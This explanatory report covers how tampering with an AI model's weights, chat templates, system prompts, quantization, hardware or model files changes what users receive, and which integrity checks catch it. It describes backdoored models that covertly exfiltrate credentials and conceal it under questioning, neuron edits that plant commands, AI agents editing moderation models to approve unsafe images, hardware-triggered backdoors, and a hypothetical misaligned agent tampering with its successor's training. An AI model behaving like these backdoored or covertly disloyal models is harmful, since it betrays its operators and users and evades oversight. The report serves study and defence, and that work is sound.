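# How infrastructure compromises change AI model behavior, and which integrity checks can detect them

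## What makes up a running language model, and where can it be altered?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It gets that ability from training, in which a developer adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts its training text well. A company that offers a model to the public also uses a program that lays out the conversation, an engine that does the arithmetic, written instructions, settings files, and the machines that run it all. The programs, settings and hardware that run a model and carry requests and answers make up its serving stack. Anyone who can write to a part of that stack can change what users receive, in some cases without changing the model itself.

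### The files and where they come from

A model's learned numbers are called its weights, and a saved copy of them is a checkpoint. On disk, a model is an ordinary folder. For example, one user's copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on Hugging Face has 29 files, 15 of which contain weights. The others include a 154-line chat template and the tokenizer's files (both explained below), as well as several configuration files, including a 12-line file that sets defaults for generating text.

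Hugging Face runs a model hub, a website where people publish and download models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) call it the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Tampering with a popular repository would therefore reach far more people than tampering with a typical one, which has very few downloads.

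Users often download a model from a third party instead of its developer. Developers tend to release weights at full precision, and volunteers then produce quantized versions, which store each number less exactly so that the model fits on smaller machines. Most of these versions use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. The third party that produced a file could have changed any of its contents.

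The software that runs a model has dependencies, which are packages that a program needs in order to run. Outsiders write and update most of them. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, relies on third-party packages when a customer wants answers that follow a fixed grammar.

### From the message to the answer

Suppose someone types a question into a company's support chatbot. The company's application first gathers everything the model will read: the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before the user's message), the earlier conversation, the question, and any documents or tool results it has fetched. It then sends all of this to the model provider's gateway. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway as the layer that checks who is calling, enforces limits and content policies, and bills for usage. The gateway is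 also the customer's only way to see what the provider ran.

At this point the bundle is still a list of separate messages, which a model cannot read. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that every model of this kind, whether or not its developer trained it for chat, continues a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, each with its own number. The chat template, a small program shipped with the model, turns the messages into one continuous text with markers showing who wrote what. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and the template runs on every request. Fogel and colleagues point out that users generally take it for plain formatting, although it can contain logic like any other program. The tokenizer then cuts the finished text into tokens.

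The next component is the inference engine, the program that does the model's arithmetic. Gordic describes one such engine in *Inside vLLM*, based on its August 2025 code. When the engine starts, it loads the weights into a graphics processor's memory and keeps them there. Each new request joins a queue, and a scheduler picks which requests run in the next step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the work on a request into two phases. The engine first processes the entire prompt in one pass, then produces one new token per step.

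Each pass yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine uses these scores and its sampling settings to choose a token. One setting, the temperature, controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. When a customer asks for an answer in a fixed format, the engine can also rule tokens out by setting their scores to minus infinity, so that the model cannot produce them regardless of its weights. Generation stops at an end marker, a length limit or a stop string, and the engine turns the tokens back into text.

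That text may be an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a search, edit a file or send a payment. The model only writes the request. A separate program reads and acts on it, with whatever permissions the operator has given that program. An intruder could alter this program too.

### The output as a function of its parts

The dependence on all these parts fits in two lines. Let $u$ be the user's message together with the conversation and documents around it, $s$ the system prompt, $T$ the chat template, $\kappa$ the tokenizer, $\theta$ the weights, and $c$ the engine's code and settings. The model reads the token sequence

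$$x = \kappa\big(T(s,u)\big)$$

and the probability of an answer made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid u) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_{\theta,c}\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big).$$

*BadTemplate* (2026) uses the same kind of product, conditional on the conversation as the template formats it. A change to $s$ or $T$ enters every factor through $x$, so it can influence each word of the answer while $\theta$ stays identical to the developer's original. Different alterations can also produce the same distribution over answers, so a user who notices strange output cannot tell from the output alone which part someone changed. Checking the weight files, for instance by comparing their hashes (short fingerprints that change if any bit changes), verifies only $\theta$ and leaves the other symbols unchecked.

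The weights, template, tokenizer and code stay the same from one request to the next, but the sequence $x$ changes. *SMetric* (2026) notes that the model keeps no state across requests, so an application has to resend the whole history each time. A corrupted message can therefore affect the model only while it remains in that history.

*Simple is Better* (2026) describes serving as stateful, in the sense that engines keep the intermediate results of text they have already processed. They store these results in a key-value cache and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. *SMetric* reports that the cache for a single request of 128,000 tokens takes up about 32 gigabytes on Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model. A correct cache saves work and has essentially no effect on the answer. A faulty or corrupted one could give the model the wrong context. *BlockJack* (2026) studies attacks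 of roughly this sort, in which induced faults redirect cache lookups between customers who share a machine.

### Integrity, and whose authorization counts

Computer security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), availability (the system works when people need it), and integrity (nobody has changed the system's data or programs without authorization). For a language model, stealing the weights breaks confidentiality, overloading the data center breaks availability, and secretly changing the weights or training data breaks integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that integrity gets too little attention. Companies already protect availability because outages cost them money, and the research organization RAND has published a framework for keeping weights confidential, but Banerjee and Aarne find no comparable framework for integrity.

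A count of the research literature partly supports this. Zhou and colleagues coded 120 studies on the security of model services and found that 44.2% concentrate on what they call behavioral integrity. That label mostly covers users or web pages persuading an unaltered model to break its rules, which is a different problem from tampering. Only 13.3% concentrate on service integrity, meaning whether the provider runs what it promised, or on one of two other goals.

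Service integrity also exposes an ambiguity in the word "authorization". A provider that quietly replaces the model with a cheaper one has authorized the change itself, and the customer has still not received what the contract named. Zhou and colleagues write the customer's condition as

$$D\big(S(x),\, M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in the workload,}$$

where $M^*(x)$ is the distribution of answers from the promised model, $S(x)$ is the distribution from whatever actually serves the request, and $D$ is an agreed measure of the distance between them. (A second condition requires honest billing.) The allowance $\epsilon$ is there because the same weights give slightly different numbers on different hardware, or when the engine groups requests differently. Small deviations are thus normal, which gives a small malicious change some room to hide.

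### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on integrity by their effect on the model. Model sabotage makes the model less capable or less reliable, for instance by lowering its intelligence or wasting computing power. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker's purposes.

They consider sabotage fairly easy to notice because developers measure performance all the time. Banerjee was a little less confident in an earlier essay on the same subject, writing that some attacks might harm real work without changing benchmark scores, and that engineers may struggle to find the cause even when a score drops.

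Subversion comes in three increasingly sophisticated forms. The simplest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent tilt toward one government's positions. Because the tilt shows up everywhere, evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions, although they may well disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

A basic backdoor is harder to find. It is a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input or circumstance chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. A coding model might write sound code for everyone except one government's programmers. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a test happens to activate it. Banerjee describes a trade-off for the attacker. A trigger broad enough to reach many victims will probably also fire during the developer's own tests, while one obscure enough to stay hidden affects only the few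 places where it occurs.

Banerjee and Aarne rank secret loyalties as the gravest long-term threat. A model with a secret loyalty advances someone's interests across many situations and needs no trigger. The attack method could be the same as for a backdoor, such as poisoning the training data, but the model must also be able to plan, adapt and conceal its aims on the attacker's behalf. When they wrote, Banerjee and Aarne thought existing models could not yet do this but might in the near future, an assessment that will date quickly.

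*AI Integrity* describes one case from outside a laboratory, though it is less clear than it looks. It reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and that users could then switch off the model's safeguards. Banerjee's earlier essay instead describes xAI's Grok 4 picking up a similar weakness from the researcher's many public posts. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and reports knowing of no evidence that repositories were deliberately poisoned. Both accounts describe public text leaving a working trigger in a production model, but they are weak evidence that a hostile actor has already carried out a planned subversion.

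Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data first among the routes an attacker could take. They worry less about crude damage to the weights, such as setting many of them to zero, because a developer who has kept earlier checkpoints can spot it by comparison. They worry more about a model swap, in which an intruder trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it, bypassing every protection on the training data. They have a similar concern about someone swapping the system prompt.

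### Who could make such a change

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, since states have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging other technologies. Insiders, who already have legitimate access, come next. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual requests. Terrorist groups might try, but probably only with simple methods such as poisoning public data.

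The remaining candidate is an AI agent whose goals have drifted from its developer's. AI companies use their own models to write code and increasingly to do research, so such an agent could have direct access to its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne again doubted that the models of the time were capable enough, but expected that to change.

They leave out ordinary criminals, reasoning that stealing weights or demanding ransom pays better than corrupting a model. That is reasonable for subversion, but thieves do target AI infrastructure, as a case below shows.

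An attacker's access matters more to a defender than the attacker's motive. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach. Some can influence only the training data, while others can supply add-on weights or data for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A supply-chain attacker can tamper with model files, tokenizers and packages, and an insider or operator has access to prompts, model versions and deployment settings. The customer's risks and ability to inspect the system also depend on how they obtain the model. With a public service, the provider controls the weights, the engine and the gateway, and the customer can't inspect any of them. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can inspect all three, but it takes on the risk of every file and package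 it installs.

### Three outcomes

A break-in somewhere in the stack can end in three ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

An attacker may control the host machine without changing the model. Lee (2026) recounts in *Inference-Layer Security* that in March 2026 the group TeamPCP put credential-stealing code into builds of LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to language models, and Trivy, a security scanner. The code stole secrets for Amazon's cloud and GitHub, which gave access to the AI systems those secrets unlocked. Lee reports no altered model. Stolen secrets might let an intruder reach the weights or the system prompt, but changing either would be a second step, and an investigator would need separate evidence of it.

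The model may instead perform one planted action. For their experiments, Fogel and colleagues built altered templates that make the model give false answers or insert the attacker's links when a trigger appears. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. The weights are untouched, and restoring the original template removes the behavior.

The third possibility is that the model's general dispositions change, so that it acts differently even in situations the attacker never specified. Secret loyalties would be one example, and a consistent political bias is another. A standing instruction in the system prompt can produce behavior that looks similar from outside, but the behavior stops once somebody deletes the instruction. Sabotage is harder to classify, because a model that has become worse at everything has changed in general without acquiring a new aim.

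How long a change lasts depends on where the attacker makes it. Fogel and colleagues list poisoned training and altered templates as surviving a model reload, but not system-prompt injection. An instruction injected only into a running deployment does disappear on reload, but if the attacker edits the saved configuration that supplies the application's prompt, the instruction returns with every restart. Similarly, a change to the weights in memory is lost when the engine restarts and loads a fresh copy from disk, so an attacker has to alter the weights on disk for the change to last.

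| Component | Who can write to it | Does a change survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose public text the developer collects; data suppliers; insiders | Yes, once training has carried its effect into the weights |
| Weights on disk | Developer's staff; whoever repackages the model; an intruder with storage access | Yes |
| Weights in memory | The engine; anyone who controls the machine | No, the engine reloads them from disk |
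| Chat template and tokenizer | Developer; whoever repackages the model; operator | Yes |
| System prompt | Operator; an intruder in the application or its settings | Only if the change is in the saved configuration |
| Engine and dependencies | Package maintainers; operator's engineers; an intruder in either group's accounts | Yes, until someone installs a clean version |
| Sampling settings | Operator; the customer, for a single request | Only if the change is in the saved configuration |
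| Key-value cache | The engine, from customers' requests; an attacker who can induce memory faults | Not in processor memory; possibly in a separate cache store |
| Gateway and tool-running program | Provider, operator or reseller; an intruder in their systems | Yes, if the change is in the program's files |

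## What can changed weights make a model do?

In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered an open model called GPT-J-6B so that it would state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded the altered copy to Hugging Face. The demonstration, called PoisonGPT, used a technique that researchers had developed for updating single facts in a model's weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the altered copy still performed normally on standard benchmarks, so its scores would have given users no reason to distrust it.

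Researchers have since gone beyond making a model state one falsehood, and have built models whose weights make them leak secrets, approve forbidden images or behave differently on different machines. An attacker can replace the whole checkpoint with one trained elsewhere, edit a few weights in the existing one, or flip bits in the memory of a machine running the model. These methods give the attacker very different degrees of control.

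Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran on their own machines, using their own copies of models. None of the papers described below documents real-world use of weights altered by a hostile actor. PoisonGPT was uploaded to a public site, but its makers put it there as a warning.

### Replacing the whole checkpoint

A replacement checkpoint gives the attacker the most freedom, because it can have any behavior that training can produce. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), of the security company JFrog, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to steal secrets when it has access to a shell, a tool that runs commands on a computer. If a shell is available at the start of a conversation, the model issues one command that reads a secret, such as an access key, from the machine and sends it out. It then answers the user's question as usual without mentioning the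 theft. Training took about three hours on a single Apple M2 Max chip.

The deployment itself triggers the behavior, so no user has to type anything in particular. Someone who vets the model in an ordinary chat window gives it no shell, so the model seems harmless. Haryati and Zychlinski confirmed that the behavior did not appear in that setting. When they wrote system prompts forbidding the behavior, the model still carried it out in all 20 trials. It disclosed nothing in ten attempts to question it directly. These samples are small.

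Safetensors is a file format that stores weights as pure data, so it cannot run hidden code when a program loads it. Haryati and Zychlinski argue that this makes a model safe to load but does not affect what the model does once it has tools. They are objecting to the common belief that a downloaded model is safe if it comes in this format.

The experiment also shows how such an attack can fail. The test machine blocked all outgoing traffic except DNS lookups, which translate website names into numerical addresses, and the secret leaked out through those lookups. Operators tend to leave this path open because little software works without it. Allowing lookups only for approved names stopped the leak, and the refused lookups became a warning sign. The attack also needs a secret the model can access and a tool-running program that executes commands without asking anyone for approval. An operator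 can remove each of these conditions without knowing anything about the weights.

Other teams have trained similar agents. Haryati and Zychlinski describe one kind that behaves properly until a certain year, then leaks credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Another cost less than $50 to train.

### Editing a few neurons

Fine-tuning spreads its changes widely through a model. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft asked how few weights an attacker would need to change to control an agent. Their method, Lazarus, edits fewer than ten neurons. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work, it edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, found the core idea in February 2026. The researchers then spent months formalizing it, testing it on other models and developing defenses.

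A neuron in this sense is a small unit inside one of the model's layers. It responds more or less strongly to the text so far and adds something to the model's running computation in proportion to its response. If $h$ stands for the model's internal state at some point in the text, a layer with $N$ neurons adds

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\, v_n ,$$

where $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds and $v_n$ is the direction in which it pushes the result. Some neurons hardly ever respond to ordinary text. For such a dormant neuron $a_n(h)$ is close to zero, so the product $a_n(h)\,v_n$ is also close to zero, and removing the neuron barely changes the model's predictions.

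Lazarus edits dormant neurons so that they respond strongly when the trigger is present. Each one then pushes the model toward a particular next token, so a planted command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. On ordinary text, the edited neurons still respond very weakly, so they add almost nothing, whatever $v_n$ now contains. The edit leaves the rest of the network unchanged, which explains why the model keeps its skills.

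The researchers measured how often the edited models produced the complete planted text, which in these tests was a harmless command that prints a short message. The table shows results for triggers that appear while the agent is working, for example in a tool's output.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used to fit the edit | Planted text when the trigger is present | Planted text when it is absent |
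|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | none seen |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | none seen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | none seen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | none seen |

The method also worked on a third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. The method's reliability varies between models, and the larger Qwen model needed far more examples before it worked more than half the time.

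These percentages come from a somewhat artificial test. At each position in recorded sessions, the test checked whether the model's prediction matched the planted text, with the earlier part of that text already supplied. An agent in use has to produce the whole sequence on its own. Only the 8B model was tested on this harder task, and its rates remained high, at 98.7% and 98.9% for the two types of trigger.

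The model had no accidental activations in 2,169 trigger-free sessions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14% (at 95% confidence). In the harder test, it produced the planted text without a trigger in 0.14% of sessions for one trigger type, or about three sessions. An agent that handles thousands of tasks might therefore occasionally produce the planted text without a trigger and reveal the tampering.

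Ordinary benchmarks would be unlikely to expose the edit. On two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original Qwen model solved 62% of the first set and 66% of the second on a single try. The edited versions solved between 58% and 60% of the first set and between 65% and 66% of the second. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and both edited versions completed 37. Each model had only one attempt per task, so that gap may be due to chance. Even a real loss of this size would look like the ordinary effect of repackaging a model.

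### What limits the damage

An edit to seven neurons can make a model write only a few words, but an agent's words can be commands. A short command can start a much longer program stored elsewhere, which runs with whatever access the agent has. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the scale of the harm depends on the agent's permissions, not on the size of the edit. The same edited model could hand over a company's credentials in one deployment and do no harm in another, where it works in an isolated container and a person approves each command.

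The edit is also much less reliable when the attacker does not know which agent the victim uses, because a tool-running program acts only on text in the exact format it expects, and formats differ between agents. One edit to Qwen3.6-27B, intended to work across several agents, produced the right text in 75% and 26% of triggered cases for two agents whose formats the edited model had learned, and in 40% for a third whose format was new to it.

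Lazarus plants a fixed action in the model rather than a secret loyalty. Some other edits change how a model handles a whole class of requests. Zeng and colleagues cite several methods that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, whenever a trigger appears. The attacker still has to be there to make those requests.

### Handing the edit to an AI agent

Finding and adjusting the right neurons used to take an expert. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the whole job. They gave the agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, a goal in plain language, a model's weights and some measuring tools, but did not allow any training. The targets were five small vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Three screen images for unsafe content, and two read text in pictures and documents. Each edit had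 to make the model react to a change in the image too faint for a person to see, without affecting its normal behavior.

On the screening models, the faint change led to a "safe" verdict in 93% to 100% of cases. The edits still worked at least 95% of the time under moderation policies that the agents had not seen while editing. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by at most two percentage points. On the two document readers, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in 78% to 100% of cases. The lowest figure came from long, narrow receipts, where the failed attempts produced garbled versions of the attacker's answer, never the correct one.

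The agents changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights in the screening models. No successful run cost more than $30, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run. Much as in Lazarus, the agents often chose neurons that ordinary inputs barely activate. Two groups found such neurons in different kinds of models, which suggests that they are common.

A screening model has no shell access or credentials, so the harm depends on how the platform uses its verdict. If the platform publishes every image the model calls safe, an attacker can get a prohibited image published by changing the weights so that the model calls it safe. The attacker gains much less if a second check follows.

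Dabholkar and colleagues also tested the common suggestion that quantizing a model might remove a backdoor by rounding away the small changes that carry it. In one screening model, the backdoor survived intact at both quantization levels they tried. In most of the others, quantization disabled the backdoor but also damaged the model's normal answers, often badly enough to make the model useless. The unedited originals kept working after the same treatment, so the edits were responsible for the damage. An operator might notice a model that breaks when quantized, but because one backdoor survived, nobody can rely on quantization to remove them.

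### Are changes to the weights easy to spot?

Banerjee and Aarne use crude examples to argue that developers can fairly easily spot direct changes to the weights. One is the zeroed weights already mentioned. The other is random noise, which raises the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) sharply above the values recorded for earlier checkpoints.

For this kind of damage they are surely right, but Lazarus does not fit the description. It leaves no block of zeros, and its effect on the loss is tiny. If $p$ is the original model's distribution over the next token and $q$ the edited model's, then the rise in loss on text that the original model itself wrote is

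$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log p(y)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Zeng and colleagues report this distance for trigger-free text. With the full set of examples it was 0.0022 for the 8B model, which means that the edited copy gives each token of the original's text about 0.2% less probability on average. With only 23 examples it was 0.018, still small. Developers usually measure loss on text by people, so the match is not exact, but nobody should expect the sharp jump that noise produces.

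A developer who compares the files' hashes will still catch the edit. How easily a defender can detect an edit therefore depends largely on having a trustworthy original. The company that trained the model normally has one, but a user who downloads a volunteer's quantized version may not, and quantization itself changes almost every number in the model. Zeng and colleagues still recommend comparing such copies with the model they are supposedly derived from, because fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while an edit like theirs changes a few groups of weights by a lot. A defender without an original has to search the weights for unusual structure, which caught most edited copies in the Lazarus experiments and all of them in *TrojanMaxxing*.

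Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap of the whole model than about direct changes to its weights, and they propose checksums and signed checkpoints to guard against a swap. These checks would also catch a seven-neuron edit made after signing. Their confidence about direct changes is justified for crude damage and for developers who keep good records, but not for small, deliberate edits in a model file from an unknown source.

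### Flipping bits in memory

The weights can also change while the model is running. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, and very rapid access to one row of cells can disturb the charge in a neighboring row until a bit flips. Security researchers had demonstrated this effect, called Rowhammer, on the memory of ordinary processors for years. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, producing eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000.

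A single flip can do great damage because of how computers store numbers. In the common 16-bit format, a weight has the value

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right),$$

where $s$, $e$ and $m$ are whole numbers stored in separate groups of bits. For a weight smaller than 2, the top bit of $e$ is zero. Flipping it to one adds 16 to $e$ and so multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and drowns out everything around it.

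Lin and colleagues tested five image classifiers and found that a single flip could cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. These networks were older and much smaller than today's language models. The researchers also assumed that the attacker's program shares the card's memory with the victim's and that error correction, which repairs stray flips, is switched off. Cloud customers can switch it off, and some have a reason to, since it reduces speed and available memory. The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in January 2025.

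In this report's terms, that is model sabotage. Giving a model a new behavior requires coordinated changes to many weights. Even the Lazarus edit, which changes only seven neurons, involves tens of thousands of numbers, whereas *GPUHammer* had eight bit flips at places the chip largely determined. Most later work on memory faults also just breaks the model. *JITterFlip* (2026) flips one bit in the main processor's memory, in the software that directs the graphics card, and gets either gibberish or correct answers that arrive much more slowly.

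*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) studies single bit flips that change what a language model says without stopping it from working. Earlier work cited in *JITterFlip* removes a model's refusals with fewer than 25 well-chosen flips. Flipping exactly the chosen bits in a real chip is harder than choosing them, however. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN* that earlier backdoors of this type were designed without accounting for which flips the hardware would actually produce. As a result, stray flips weakened both the backdoor and the model's normal accuracy, and the results varied a lot from chip to chip. *ROBBIN* takes each chip's pattern of faults into account and reports backdoors that remain effective across devices. Bit flips can therefore subvert a model in the laboratory, but the attacker has to know the particular hardware well.

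A newer attack, GPUBreach, gives an intruder more control. According to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026), it uses bit flips to read and write anywhere in the graphics card's memory, and then to take over the whole machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two other teams published related attacks on graphics memory at about the same time. An intruder who can write freely to memory no longer depends on lucky flips. However, the demonstrations on AI models cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0% and copied the weights of language models, without giving any model a new aim.

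### When the served copy differs from the audited copy

All the checks so far assume that the copy someone tests behaves like the copy that users get. Quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, can break that assumption. Many different full-precision models share the same compressed version, so good behavior before rounding does not guarantee good behavior after it. Researchers had already planted backdoors that quantization activates in other neural networks. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues were the first to study the risk in large language models. They produced models that seemed benign at full precision and became harmful once a user compressed them with standard tools.

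*ReQOR* (2026) studies three ways a compressed model can do harm. The model may insert the attacker's content into its answers, refuse harmless requests, or comply with dangerous requests that the full-precision model refuses. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the idea to agents. In a small test on a harmless request, the full-precision agent never made the unwanted tool call, while the 4-bit copy made it alongside the legitimate call in all 10 runs. It did so whether or not the prompt contained a planted phrase, so compression alone triggered the call.

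The danger arises when people compress a model after testing it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes an organization that tests and approves a model at full precision, then lets users compress it for smaller devices. The attacker needs no further access after the download. An insider who knows which compression method the organization uses can prepare for it, while an outsider has to hope that the effect carries over to whichever method the users pick. The bad behavior may also be mistaken for the ordinary weakness of a compressed model. Quality scores are not much help. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) notes that good scores on ordinary tasks can conceal remaining risks even in compressed models that nobody has attacked.

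Hardware can play the same role without compression. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips use different orders. These differences are normally too small to matter. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a model to amplify them until its output depended on the kind of machine it ran on. Given identical requests, their altered version of Qwen3-4B was about three times more likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform than elsewhere. Its scores on two general benchmarks were comparable across platforms. The attacker has to know which model and platform the victim uses and have access to a similar machine, which is often easy to get because cloud providers rent out many of these platforms.

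In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated a related technique, Weight2Shell, which exploits the fact that some machines round extremely small numbers to zero while others keep them. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes an altered Qwen model that replied politely to a greeting on a server with an NVIDIA A100, but responded to the same greeting on a MacBook with a tool call that opened the Calculator app. CertiK reports that the technique can also make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The weights on the two machines were identical, so comparing their hashes would have shown no difference.

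An attacker can also place part of a backdoor outside the model's weights. *HAMLOCK*, by Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, splits one between a neural network and the custom chip that runs it. This is another laboratory design, and the attacker must control the hardware as well as the model.

An auditor faces the same problem whether the difference comes from rounding or from the chip. Loose and colleagues warn that once someone has altered a model in this way, safety results from the auditor's platform no longer apply to the one that serves users. Auditors have to test the exact compressed file that users will get, on the same kind of hardware and with the same software.

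## What can a malicious model file do when it is loaded?

The altered models described so far cause harm through their answers. Some model files can cause harm earlier, while a program is still reading them, because their format lets them contain instructions as well as numbers. Such a file needs no backdoor in its weights, and in several recent cases it contained no working model at all.

### Why reading a file can run code

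While a model is running, its layers and weights are held in the computer's memory as connected objects. Serialization means writing those objects to a file so that a program can load them later. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that this spares developers from retraining a model each time they need it. A file format can store the objects' values along with a description of how they fit together, or it can store instructions for rebuilding the objects.

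Pickle, the format built into the Python programming language, stores instructions that Python carries out one at a time to assemble the model. Some of them look up a Python function by name and call it with inputs from the file. A legitimate file might call the function that turns stored bytes into an array of weights, but a file can name almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. Those commands run with the permissions of the program loading the model, before anyone has typed a question. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have warned about this publicly since 2011. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, adopted pickle anyway because it is convenient and can save nearly any object.

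Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only numbers and a description of them. The description gives the name, shape and number type of each tensor (an array of weights). The format has no way to express "call this function", so the loader has nothing to execute. The description also fixes how long the file must be. If tensor $i$ contains $n_i$ numbers of $b_i$ bytes each, the numbers take up exactly

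$$\sum_i n_i\, b_i \ \text{bytes.}$$

A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each takes 33,554,432 bytes. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader refuses a file that its tensors do not fill exactly. This prevents anyone from attaching a program to the end of the file. GGUF loaders, by contrast, ignore extra bytes, and in 2026 an attacker used this to hide a Windows program in files with altered chat templates.

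Researchers do not fully agree on which other formats are safe. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) rates five of 15 formats as open to malicious code, four as partly open, and six as safe. The five open formats are all specific to Python, as pickle is. Casey and colleagues rate only safetensors as safe among the eight formats they list. The two teams disagree about ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. Casey and colleagues do not rate it as safe because an attacker can hide commands in the file's descriptive notes and then trick the user into running them, though a pickle attack doesn't need that second step.

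### Attacks on the machine

The code in a malicious file usually attacks the computer rather than the model. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine through which an attacker can run commands. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe, and Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report. ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a method, since neither imitated a popular model. Rapid7, another security company, found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that give an outsider control of a computer.

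Zhao and colleagues monitored over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial company Ant Group. They found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,700, and nine datasets with malicious loading scripts. The malicious code opened reverse shells, stole passwords saved in browsers, and gathered information about the machine.

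The cases from 2026 have similar aims, but the code does not always arrive in a pickle file:

- In March, a pickle file of about 10 kilobytes posed as a Qwen2 model and opened a reverse shell. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports 108 downloads in three days.
- In May, a repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. It showed over 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).
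- From September, someone published 31 repositories, most of them posing as small Qwen2 models. Their Python code secretly mined cryptocurrency, and some versions also opened a reverse shell. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarizes the findings of the company Pluto Security.
- In November, an AI agent built a credential-stealing fake of a Llama model. It tested the file on its own machine and so published its own keys, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts from JFrog's research. JFrog knew of no other victim.

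The known damage is much smaller than the download counts suggest. The mining repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, but Antipov reports the researchers' warning that this is not the number of infected servers. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

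Investigators reported no code that changed a working model's answers in any of these cases. The March file, the most popular mining repository and the November agent's second upload contained no real weights, so there was no working model to alter. The attackers used the model's name to lure users into loading the files. A user would soon notice that the supposed model gave no answers, but the malicious code would already have run.

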